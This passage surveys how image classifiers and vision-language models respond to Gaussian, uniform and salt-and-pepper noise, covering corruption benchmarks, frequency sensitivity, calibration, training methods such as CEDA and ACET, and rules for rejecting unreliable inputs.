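Lowering an image's contrast before adding noise also reduces clipping. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) reduced the contrast of greyscale photographs to 30%, which confines brightness to the range from 0.35 to 0.65. They then added uniform noise between −w and w. No pixels needed clipping up to w = 0.35, but 17.2% of pixels did at w = 0.6 and 44.4% at w = 0.9. Lowering the contrast also makes the noise stronger relative to the image. Noise with w = 0.35 has a standard deviation of 0.20, which is equivalent, relative to image contrast, to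 a standard deviation of 0.67 on the original photograph.

Salt-and-pepper noise never needs clipping, but its mean still isn't zero. If it replaces a share ρ of the pixels, half with black and half with white, a black pixel gains ρ/2 on average and a white one loses ρ/2. The noise's energy also depends on the image. At ρ = 20%, the expected squared change is 0.10 for a black pixel and 0.05 for a mid-grey one.

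### Measurements with Gaussian, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise

Geirhos and colleagues compared three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs with people who saw each image for 200 milliseconds. Both chose among 16 categories, such as "dog" or "bottle". As uniform noise increased, the networks' accuracy fell faster than people's. People spread their answers about evenly over the categories, but ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image that had strong uniform noise.

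In the same study, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on clean colour images was close to chance on moderate levels of both uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. Training from scratch on one kind of noise didn't help with the other. The two kinds look much alike to people, so visual similarity is a poor guide to how a network will respond.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Three of them are noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. A network's corruption error for one kind of damage is

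CE = 100 × (sum of its error rates over the five severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

AlexNet, an early convolutional network, therefore scores 100 on every kind of damage.

| Network | Error on clean images | CE, Gaussian noise | CE, shot noise | CE, impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 89 | 91 | 95 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 82 | 83 | 88 |
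| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 80 | 82 | 83 |

Each column has its own AlexNet baseline, so the similar scores in each row don't show that the three kinds of noise are equally difficult. ResNet-50 makes 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but only 17% to 20% fewer on noisy ones. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so the noise that reaches a network isn't exactly Gaussian. This may matter little, since Geirhos and colleagues found no noteworthy difference between JPEG and a lossless format in their noise experiments.

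### Low and high frequencies

The spatial frequencies of noise describe how it is correlated across pixels. Low-frequency noise changes slowly across the image and gently varies the brightness of whole areas, while high-frequency noise changes from one pixel to the next and looks like fine grain. *The Shape of Events* (2026) shows examples of both. Independent Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies on average, whereas natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies.

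If the noise has the same statistics everywhere in the image and we ignore edge effects, the variance uᵀΣu becomes a sum over frequencies. Each term is the noise energy at that frequency times the squared size of u's component there. A classifier is vulnerable if its gradient and the noise have energy at the same frequencies.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured this sensitivity by adding one frequency at a time, always with the same total energy. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. They also tested filtered Gaussian noise, rescaled to length 8 in each colour channel, an average change of about 0.25 per pixel value. The narrowest low-frequency noise contained nine of the 1,024 frequency components in each channel. On this noise, an ordinary network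 made less than half as many errors as networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations, but it made many more errors than those networks when the noise was high-frequency.

However, the energy at each frequency doesn't fully describe the damage. Yin and colleagues built noise with the same average spectrum as artificial fog and trained a network on it. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Fog has a structure that random noise with the same spectrum lacks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that sensitivity to particular frequencies also depends on the dataset, training method and architecture.

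Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how strongly high-frequency perturbations affect newer models. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that the image features of CLIP, which matches images with text, shift much more under middle- and high-frequency perturbations than under low-frequency ones. Low-frequency attacks needed to change each pixel value by up to 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks of 2/255. By contrast, in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) found that high-frequency corruptions changed the answers of vision-language models least in three of four experiments. They tested Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, which answer written questions about an image.

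Bucarelli and colleagues predict the change in the answer with a sum much like uᵀΣu. They multiply the corruption's energy in each frequency band by the share of the model's attention pattern in that band, then add the products. Only 3% to 5% of the attention pattern lies in the highest band, which would explain the small effect.

The two findings may be compatible. The attacks on CLIP use the worst perturbation found within a band, up to a fixed size, while corruptions such as blur, JPEG compression and brightness changes differ in energy. Bucarelli and colleagues point out that most realistic corruptions have little energy at high frequencies, so a small effect there doesn't prove low sensitivity. They also divide the frequencies more finely, and much of what earlier papers call "high" falls into their middle bands. A comparison with equal energy in each band, like the one Yin and colleagues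 ran, would show how much disagreement remains.

### Accuracy of current models in noise

In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), Kim, Kawano and colleagues tested 1,174 pretrained vision models on ImageNet with and without Gaussian noise. They ranked the models by accuracy in each condition and counted a rise in rank with noise as a sign of robustness. The table shows six vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches before processing it.

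| Vision transformer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in noise | Points lost | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel patches, ImageNet only | 79.2% | 62.2% | 16.9 | up 375 |
| 32-pixel patches, ImageNet only | 74.9% | 58.4% | 16.5 | up 506 |
| 16-pixel patches, larger training set | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 | up 65 |
| 32-pixel patches, larger training set | 80.7% | 65.3% | 15.4 | up 327 |
| 16-pixel patches, larger training set, 384-pixel images | 86.0% | 70.9% | 15.1 | down 79 |
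| 16-pixel patches, CLIP pretraining | 85.9% | 70.8% | 15.1 | down 74 |

All but the fifth use images 224 pixels wide. The accuracies only weakly support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that larger patches make these models more robust. With the larger training set, the model with 32-pixel patches lost more accuracy than the one with 16-pixel patches and was less accurate in both conditions, but it rose much further in the ranking. A model that starts near the bottom of a ranking can rise much further than it can fall. Their conclusion about resolution is sounder, since enlarging the images from 224 to 384 pixels increased the loss of accuracy in most of the pairs they list.

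Results for vision-language models are harder to compare, because these models answer questions instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found them fairly robust to many common corruptions but more affected by others, including Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found them most sensitive to spatial distortions and resampling.

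Two tests with identical noise can also give different results because one uses wordier questions. Bucarelli and colleagues surrounded short questions with polite filler that didn't change their meaning. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, this reduced the variance of the changes in the correct answer's log-probability by 59% to 87%, depending on the question.

Mild noise can even raise accuracy without making the model more reliable. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on 19 corruptions and found that mild ones sometimes improved accuracy while making the probabilities of the answer options less trustworthy. Some wrong answers became right for no stable reason. The researchers had selected images on which corruption changes the predictions, so such changes are probably rarer in ordinary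 use.

### Calibration under corruption

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups the predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. An ECE of 0.09 means an average gap of nine percentage points.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) measured calibration error on ImageNet-C. The error grew with the severity of the corruption for a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer, as earlier studies had found, but shrank for the newer ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA models.

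The newer models are underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt, for example, is 86.2% accurate but has an ECE of 0.094. Corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, which narrows the gap between them. Suppose a model is 86% accurate with 77% confidence on clean images, and 65% accurate with 63% confidence on corrupted ones. Its gap falls from nine points to two because its accuracy drops by 21 points and its confidence by only 14. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that the newer models recognise corrupted images as unreliable.

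The same mechanism explains why correcting confidence on clean images can increase calibration error on noisy ones. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant chosen on clean data, reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean images to 0.016. For EVA, it raised the error by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, because it removed the underconfidence that had compensated for the damage from noise.

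*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) likewise found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models are better calibrated on shifted data than classifiers trained from scratch. Vision-language models can still be badly calibrated when their inputs are altered. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), four models were at least 92.5% accurate on clean inputs but only 41% to 60% accurate under blur, cropping and misleading text, with an ECE between 0.156 and 0.303. These figures don't measure calibration under pixel noise. Hekler and colleagues' curves average over 19 corruptions, so good average calibration could hide poor calibration on noise.

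### How normalisation and pooling respond to noise

Batch normalisation rescales a network's features with fixed statistics from training, while layer normalisation uses those of the current image.

Suppose a layer's features have variance 1 on a clean image and noise adds variance 3. With batch normalisation using fixed statistics, the signal keeps its size and the total standard deviation doubles. Layer normalisation keeps the total standard deviation at 1, which halves the signal. The signal-to-noise ratio is the same in both cases, but the effects on confidence can differ. If halving the signal reduces a two-class logit gap from 5 to 2.5, confidence falls from 99.3% to 92.4%. With batch normalisation, the gap still averages 5 but varies more, and some predictions may be confidently wrong.

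Noise also causes systematic shifts inside the network, similar to the shift from clipping. If a ReLU unit's clean input is zero, adding noise with standard deviation s raises its average output by about 0.4s. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small window, also shifts values upward. If nine equal values receive independent noise with standard deviation s, the largest exceeds the clean value by about 1.5s on average. Batch normalisation doesn't correct these shifts, because it subtracts a fixed mean computed from training images without the noise.

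Average pooling has no such bias and divides the variance of independent noise by the number of values in the window. When Kim and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling near the input of a ResNet-50, accuracy on noisy photographs rose from 27.3% to 43.1% for aircraft, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% for birds.

The evidence on batch normalisation is limited. In the ImageNet-C table, adding it to VGG-19 reduces the corruption error for the three kinds of noise by 7% to 9%. It also reduces the error on clean images by 6.5%, so most of the gain may come from the network being more accurate overall.

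The constants that scale the image before it enters the network have a clearer effect. CLIP models divide each colour channel by about 0.26, while many other vision transformers divide by 0.5. The same noise in a photograph is therefore up to 1.91 times as large when it enters a CLIP model. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models to recognise pet breeds with each set of constants. In one of them, changing the divisor from 0.26 to 0.5 raised accuracy in noise from 54.0% to 75.6%. In a transformer trained with ordinary labels, the same change raised it only from 88.2% to 89.2%. The factor of 1.91 can't be the whole explanation, since a network could learn to undo a fixed rescaling in its first layer.

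### What a report must state

Another researcher can repeat a noise test only if the report specifies each step that leads from the stored image to the score:

1. The brightness scale, the image size, and whether the noise comes before or after resizing and input scaling. Kim and colleagues calculate that shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels with proper smoothing leaves about a third of the energy of independent noise per pixel. Noise with σ = 0.1 added after division by 0.26 equals only 0.026 on the original brightness scale.
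2. The distribution of the noise and its covariance or measured frequency spectrum. "Low-frequency noise" is too vague without the range of frequencies and the energy in it.
3. The size as a standard deviation per pixel value and as a total length. For uniform noise, the report should state whether the number given is the half-width w or the standard deviation w/√3.
4. The number of draws per image, the random seed, and whether images share a pattern. To compare several methods fairly, the experimenter should give all of them the same noisy images, as in *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026).
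5. Any projection, with the source of the removed directions, their number, and whether the experimenter recomputed them along the way. An orthogonal path also requires the step size and the number of steps.
6. The clipping rule, the share of clipped pixels, the change in mean brightness, and how much of the final noise lies along the removed directions. The experimenter has to measure these on the images that the network actually receives, after any compression.
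7. The exact weights of the network and the mode of its normalisation layers. In training mode, batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch, so an image's prediction can depend on the other images in it. For a vision-language model, the report also needs the full wording of the question.
8. The accuracy under inherited labels, the average confidence, the calibration error and the share of predictions in each class, separately for each kind and level of noise. The clean results belong next to them.

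Publishing the noisy images in a lossless format settles most of the first six items. Other researchers still need the description of the noise model to draw new samples and check that the result wasn't specific to one set of images.

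## Training with off-manifold noise and flagging unreliable predictions

Researchers train classifiers on noisy inputs either to keep their labels correct despite the noise or to make them less confident when the input has become meaningless. Under both aims, a classifier should label a slightly noisy 7 as a 7 with high confidence. If noise has made the 7 unrecognizable, a classifier trained for the first aim should still label it 7, while one trained for the second should assign equal probability to all ten digits.

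Training a classifier on the same noisy images both to keep the original label and to spread its probability evenly across all classes produces a compromise. With ten classes and equal weight on the two targets, the loss is lowest when the model gives 55% to the original class and 5% to each of the others. That 55% is too low if the label should be kept and too high if the image no longer shows anything.

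An ideal classifier would match its confidence to the evidence left in the image. Suppose only two images are possible, a particular 3 and a particular 7 that lie 10 units apart, and each pixel receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white. A person would find the digit very hard to read, but an ideal classifier for these two images would confuse them only about three times in ten million. With a standard deviation of 5, it would be wrong 16% of the time and its average confidence would be 84%. Real digits vary in shape, so they are harder to recover, but enough evidence to classify them can still remain at noise levels well above those at which a person can read them. The conflict is therefore greatest for images that only the classifier can identify.

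### How the direction of the noise affects training

Suppose a network's output f fits its targets exactly and training minimises the squared error. Adding slight Gaussian noise with variance σ² to the inputs then adds a penalty to the expected loss:

σ²‖∇f‖² = σ²‖tangential part of ∇f‖² + σ²‖orthogonal part of ∇f‖²

Noise confined to the tangent directions penalises only the tangent part of the gradient, and orthogonal noise penalises only the orthogonal part. Plain Gaussian noise penalises both, but it mostly penalises the orthogonal part if most of the gradient is orthogonal, as it was in the ordinary network of Bordt and colleagues.

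*Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) derives the tangential penalty and tests noise that stays on or near the manifold. The simplest method projects Gaussian noise onto the tangent plane. The second moves the point in the projected direction along the straightest path within the manifold, so the noisy point stays on it. The third takes many small random steps along the manifold.

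They tested these methods on regression problems with two-dimensional surfaces in three-dimensional space, using 200 training points for most surfaces. On a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll, plain Gaussian noise left the error unchanged, while tangent noise reduced it by 38% and the two methods that stay on the surface reduced it by 53% and 54%. This makes sense because a step off the sheet can land near the next layer of the roll, where the target value is different. On the other five surfaces, the differences were within the margin of error. The experiments don't cover image classification. Slight on-manifold noise doesn't penalize the part of the gradient orthogonal to the manifold, so there is little reason to expect that training with it would make a network tolerate static.

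### Noise in directions where images hardly vary

Li, Cheng and colleagues, in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, add noise in the orthogonal directions instead. They approximate the data manifold by a flat subspace, which they find with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA ranks directions v₁, v₂, … by the variance λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the images along them. They keep an image's components along the first d directions, replace the next ten with noise and set the rest to zero:

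x′ = average image + a₁v₁ + … + a_d v_d + 10(√λ_{d+1} ξ₁v_{d+1} + … + √λ_{d+10} ξ₁₀v_{d+10})

Here aᵢ is the image's component along vᵢ, and each ξ is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The noise is ten times as strong as the variation it replaces and is unrelated to the label, so those ten directions don't help the network predict the label. The test images are unaltered.

Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the average length of the smallest adversarial perturbation they could find. They compared their method with projection alone and with TRADES, a form of adversarial training.

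| Training | DenseNet, test error | DenseNet, perturbation length | Wide ResNet, test error | Wide ResNet, perturbation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 0.090 | 9.1% | 0.113 |
| Projection, d = 800 | 7.0% | 0.160 | 9.7% | 0.193 |
| Projection and noise, d = 800 | 8.8% | 0.208 | 10.5% | 0.251 |
| Projection, d = 300 | 11.7% | 0.256 | 13.8% | 0.308 |
| Projection and noise, d = 300 | 16.5% | 0.308 | 19.1% | 0.320 |
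| TRADES | 21.2% | 0.664 | 19.4% | 0.725 |

Training with noise made the perturbations 2.2 to 3.4 times as long as ordinary training did, but most of this gain came from the projection. At d = 300, adding noise to the Wide ResNet's training lengthened the perturbations by only 4% and raised the test error by more than five points. TRADES had almost the same test error there and was more than twice as robust.

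The measured lengths also depend on the attack. The paper's introduction attributes the improvement to one attack (BIM), while the experiments use another (Carlini and Wagner's) with default settings. In a separate test, Li and colleagues combined projection to 500 dimensions with a different loss function, and accuracy was 42.5% against a ten-step attack but 24.9% against a fifty-step one. Even longer attacks might have lowered it further.

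The method changed the gradient as intended. In the ordinary DenseNet, only 4% of the gradient's squared length lay in the first 300 directions, compared with 9.8% for a random vector. After training with projection and noise at d = 300, the share was 94%. But the network trained with TRADES was far more robust with a share of only 42%, partly because its gradients were much shorter. The experiments measure resistance to adversarial perturbations, so they don't show how the networks respond to large random noise.

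### Noise on the features of rare classes

The finding that classifiers trained on unbalanced data lose accuracy on rare classes first led Ma and colleagues to add noise to those classes during training. They add it to the features, not the pixels. For a rare-class image with features z, they use

z′ = z + μλξU

where U is the direction in which the features vary least, λ is the average of the ten largest eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix, ξ is a standard Gaussian number drawn afresh for each image, and μ sets the strength. The best values of μ were between 0.01 and 0.03. Because the features change as the network learns, they recompute U after every epoch from covariance matrices saved batch by batch.

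If the last layer is linear, with a weight vector wᵢ for each class, one can work out what this noise does there. The noise adds μλξ(wᵢ · U) to the logit of class i. For small noise, the expected cross-entropy loss rises by about

½(μλ)² × variance of wᵢ · U

where the variance is over classes drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. Training can lower this penalty by making wᵢ · U the same for every class, which makes the classifier ignore that one direction. It needn't make the classifier ignore static in an image, which may move the features in many directions.

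The method raised accuracy modestly on clean test images. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest, adding the noise raised accuracy from 70.3% to 72.1% with ordinary cross-entropy training, and from 82.7% to 83.7% with GCL, a stronger method for unbalanced data. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet, Ma and colleagues report that accuracy on the rarest classes rose by 7.5 points with one network, but by only 2.4 points with a smaller network and 1.5 points with a larger one.

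The noise also made robustness more even across classes, but that test shifted the features in the same kind of direction as the training noise. Ma and colleagues found smaller gains from OPeN, which adds pure-noise images to the training set. They don't report a more direct control, which would add noise of the same size along a random feature direction. Their published code averages eigenvector entries where the formula uses eigenvalues. If the experiments used that code, the size of the noise differed from what the paper describes.

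### Networks trained on images that are mostly noise

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, corrupted whole training sets but kept the labels. They used two noise models, both with a strength p between 0 and 1. Replacement noise swaps each pixel for a random value with probability p. Additive noise changes pixel value x to (1 − p)x + pξ, where ξ is random.

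Fully connected networks with three hidden layers were trained on images with replacement noise and tested on clean ones. At a noise level of p = 0.75, where a person can hardly recognise the training images, accuracy was about 80% to 90% on MNIST and 70% to 80% on images of clothing and Japanese characters. Accuracy fell to 10%, the rate expected from guessing, only as p approached 1.

Averaging explains how a network can learn from such images. Under either noise model, the expected value of a corrupted pixel is

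(1 − p) × clean value + p × mean of the noise

The second term is the same for every image, so averaging many corrupted 7s gives a faint copy of the average clean 7 on a uniform background, even though each corrupted 7 looks like static.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues proved that very wide networks come to use these averages when the noise is heavy. Their calculation treats an infinitely wide network trained on squared error as a weighted comparison between the test image and all the training images, then keeps the largest terms for p close to 1. Let cᵢ be the average clean image of class i and c the average over all classes. Apart from random fluctuations, the network picks the class with the highest score

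sᵢ(x) = x · (cᵢ − c) / n

where n is the number of pixels. This rule holds for any depth, many activation functions, and both replacement and additive noise. With suitably normalised images and noise, a higher score means a closer match. Tahmassebpur and colleagues call the rule a nearest-class-mean classifier, which is exact only if all the class averages have the same length.

Networks with 2,048 units per layer followed the prediction closely in the experiments with replacement noise, down to about p = 0.9. With less noise, they departed from the class-average rule. The theory also predicts that the ratio of signal to noise grows in proportion to

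(1 − p)² × n × training images per class

Raising p from 0.90 to 0.97 cuts the ratio by a factor of 11, and making up for that would take 11 times as many training images. In experiments at p = 0.97, the measured ratio grew with the number of pixels and images almost exactly as predicted.

With ten equally common classes, the differences cᵢ − c in this rule sum to zero, so they span at most nine dimensions. Noise orthogonal to all of them leaves every score unchanged. But the scores are linear in x, so doubling the brightness of any image, including static, doubles the gaps between its scores. Training on heavy noise can therefore preserve labels without teaching a network to recognise that an image contains no digit.

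Tahmassebpur and colleagues added noise to both the training and test images. For a given amount of test noise, accuracy was highest when the training images had about the same amount. Even a network trained on very noisy images was most accurate on clean test images.

### Teaching a network to be uncertain about noise

Hein and colleagues pursued low confidence directly, after proving that ReLU networks become confident far from the data. In confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss is

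average cross-entropy on training images + average of log(confidence) on noise images

The second term is lowest when the network divides its probability evenly among the classes. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) first changes each pixel value in a noise image by up to 0.3 to make the network as confident as possible, then trains it to be uncertain about the altered image.

The table gives mean confidence on blurred noise and on noise altered by such a search. Each cell lists the values for ordinary training, CEDA and ACET, in that order.

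| Training set | Test error | Confidence on noise | Confidence on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51 / 0.74 / 0.66% | 46.3 / 10.0 / 10.0% | 100.0 / 10.2 / 16.2% |
| SVHN | 3.53 / 3.50 / 3.52% | 72.0 / 10.0 / 10.0% | 100.0 / 94.6 / 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87 / 8.87 / 8.44% | 82.5 / 10.0 / 10.0% | 100.0 / 98.5 / 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97 / 32.74 / 32.24% | 61.4 / 1.0 / 1.0% | 100.0 / 98.5 / 1.3% |

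Both methods train networks to spread their confidence evenly across the classes on noise, with little increase in test error, but the test noise was generated the same way as the training noise. Except on MNIST, the CEDA networks were still almost certain of their predictions on slightly altered noise, so their learned uncertainty hardly extended beyond particular noise images. ACET fixed this within the range of its search.

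Neither method reliably lowers confidence on unfamiliar photographs. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, ACET reduced mean confidence on house numbers (SVHN) from 80.0% to 26.3%, but mean confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was still 76.4%. Some networks also remained highly confident on bright static. When Hein and colleagues repeated their test with scaled and clipped static, ACET reduced the share of images classified with over 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, but only to 50.2% for the SVHN network.

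CEDA and ACET train a network to predict the label on clean digits and to assign every class equal probability on noise. Equal probabilities are right for the training noise because it contains no recognisable trace of any class. Neither method sets a target for digits with intermediate amounts of noise, where keeping the label conflicts with lowering confidence, so the network has to interpolate. Hein and colleagues don't report how confidence changes as noise is gradually added to a digit.

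### Training on ambiguous images

Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, train for low confidence on images that mix features of different training images. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Their method has four steps:

1. An autoencoder compresses each training image into a code, a list of 256 numbers for small images.
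2. The method divides the code space into one cell per training image. A random point z goes to the cell with the largest yᵢ · z + hᵢ, where yᵢ is the image's code, and the offsets hᵢ are set so that every cell receives an equal share of the random points.
3. Among pairs of neighbouring cells, the method keeps the 10% whose codes differ most in direction.
4. It blends the two codes of a pair and decodes the result into an image.

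These images make up half of each training batch, and the network learns to assign them equal probability across the classes. (The printed loss lacks a minus sign, so minimising it as written would have the opposite effect.) The decoder generates all of these images, so they lie on its low-dimensional surface and are not random static.

Tang and colleagues compared the method with several others. Each cell in the table lists ordinary training, ACET and the optimal-transport method.

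| Training set | Test error | Confidence on noise | Confidence on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.67 / 0.72 / 1.00% | 11.0 / 10.0 / 10.0% | 95.1 / 10.0 / 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.9 / 7.5 / 7.4% | 92.4 / 11.3 / 10.0% | 99.8 / 10.0 / 19.4% |
| SVHN | 3.7 / 3.5 / 4.8% | 98.4 / 97.8 / 92.4% | 93.8 / 10.0 / 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.8 / 6.9 / 7.5% | 85.6 / 64.7 / 16.2% | 98.9 / 10.0 / 26.4% |
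| CIFAR-100 | 23.0 / 26.0 / 27.7% | 92.2 / 78.9 / 71.6% | 86.5 / 1.0 / 8.9% |

The optimal-transport method greatly reduced confidence on noise for CIFAR-10 but left it at 71.6% for CIFAR-100. On plain uniform static, it spread confidence evenly across the classes for all five datasets. ACET did better on altered noise, except on MNIST, where the two were equal. The SVHN noise figures are doubtful because six of the nine methods have exactly the same value for noise as for clean test images, which looks like a copying error.

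Tang and colleagues' method raised test error on every dataset, by 4.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet, although they write that it doesn't sacrifice accuracy. On ImageNet, confidence fell by 2.6 to 8.9 points on unfamiliar photographs and textures, but they didn't measure it on noise.

ACET's confidence on CIFAR-10 noise is 64.7% in Tang and colleagues' tests and 10.0% in the original paper. Tang and colleagues took their noise recipe from a later paper, so they may have tested the networks on noise unlike the noise used in training, though differences in training could also explain the gap. Either way, a network that splits its confidence evenly among the classes on one kind of noise may not do so on another.

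### Rejecting inputs by confidence

A system can also leave the classifier as it is and reject doubtful inputs when they arrive. The simplest rule rejects an input if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hein and colleagues, a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine test images also accepted 81.8% of the noise images when the classifier had ordinary training, and none when it was trained with CEDA or ACET. It accepted 100% of the altered noise images with ordinary training, 98.3% with CEDA and 0.8% with ACET.

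Confidence hardly changes along an orthogonal path, so a rule based on confidence necessarily fails there. Detecting this noise requires a quantity that can change while the class probabilities stay the same.

### Distance from the data leaf

Grementieri and Fioresi proposed rejecting inputs that lie far from the data leaf. One could try this by running their leaf algorithm from the input towards a clean training image and measuring how far from that image it stops. The algorithm failed to return from a noisy digit, which suggests this might work.

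This check would take a lot of computation. Each step needs the gradients of ten class probabilities, so a path of 5,000 steps takes about 50,000 gradient computations for a single image. Some pairs of clean digits need even longer paths, so a limit on the number of steps would reject them too. The check would also miss adversarial perturbations that follow the gradient, because their steps stay on the leaf within a linear region. Grementieri and Fioresi do not report how many clean and how many noisy digits the check rejects, so their results do not establish whether it works.

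### Eigenvalues of the local data matrix

The eigenvalues of the local data matrix G take much less computation. We can get all the non-zero ones from a 10 × 10 table of inner products between the gradients, which requires ten gradient computations. Tron and Fioresi found far larger eigenvalues at uniform static than at MNIST digits, so a threshold on the largest eigenvalue might separate static from digits.

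It wouldn't detect noise on an orthogonal path within a linear region, because G depends only on the class probabilities and the logit gradients there, and neither changes along the kernel. In the earlier two-input classifier, the non-zero eigenvalue, 25p₁p₂, is 1.13 at both (1, 0) and the distant point (81, −60). G would change only if the noise moved the input into a region with different gradients.

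The eigenvalues also partly reflect confidence, since they shrink when one probability approaches 100%. A clean but ambiguous digit can therefore have a large eigenvalue. Comparing digits and noise with the same confidence would test whether the eigenvalues add any information beyond confidence.

### Distance in feature space

A network with 512 features and ten classes has at least 503 independent feature directions that leave the differences between its logits, and therefore its class probabilities, unchanged. Noise that moves the features along these directions can increase their distance from the training features without changing the network's confidence.

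In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested whether such a distance helps find a classifier's mistakes on ordinary images. He trained a ResNet-18 to 92.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then computed a centroid for each class by averaging the features of its correctly classified images. For a new image, he rescaled each feature by its standard deviation and measured the distance to the centroid of the predicted class.

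He scored each signal by how often it ranks a random mistake as more suspicious than a random correct prediction. Confidence and entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, each did so 92.3% of the time, and feature distance did so 82.2% of the time. Combining all three in a logistic regression gave 88.1%, worse than confidence alone.

Gogulapati also chose rejection thresholds that keep the error rate among accepted images below 5%, with a statistical guarantee. With thresholds set on 1,000 labelled images, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and the three-signal combination accepted 80.6%. With only 250 labelled images, neither distance nor the combination could meet the guarantee. Because the guarantee covers 315 candidate rules at once, even a rule that makes no errors must accept at least 171 of those 250 images to qualify.

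This is good evidence that a simple centroid distance adds nothing for this classifier on clean images, though it comes from one training run. It doesn't show whether the distance would help on noisy images. Mistakes on clean images often involve two plausible classes, which confidence already reflects, while orthogonal noise leaves confidence unchanged. The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so it no longer holds when noise is added.

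The centroid distance ignores correlations between features, which could matter for off-manifold noise. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so they almost always rise and fall together. An input that is 0.5 above the mean on one and 0.5 below the mean on the other is only half a standard deviation away on each. But the difference between the features has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and this input shifts it by 1, or about seven standard deviations. Gogulapati did not test the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account and would flag this input.
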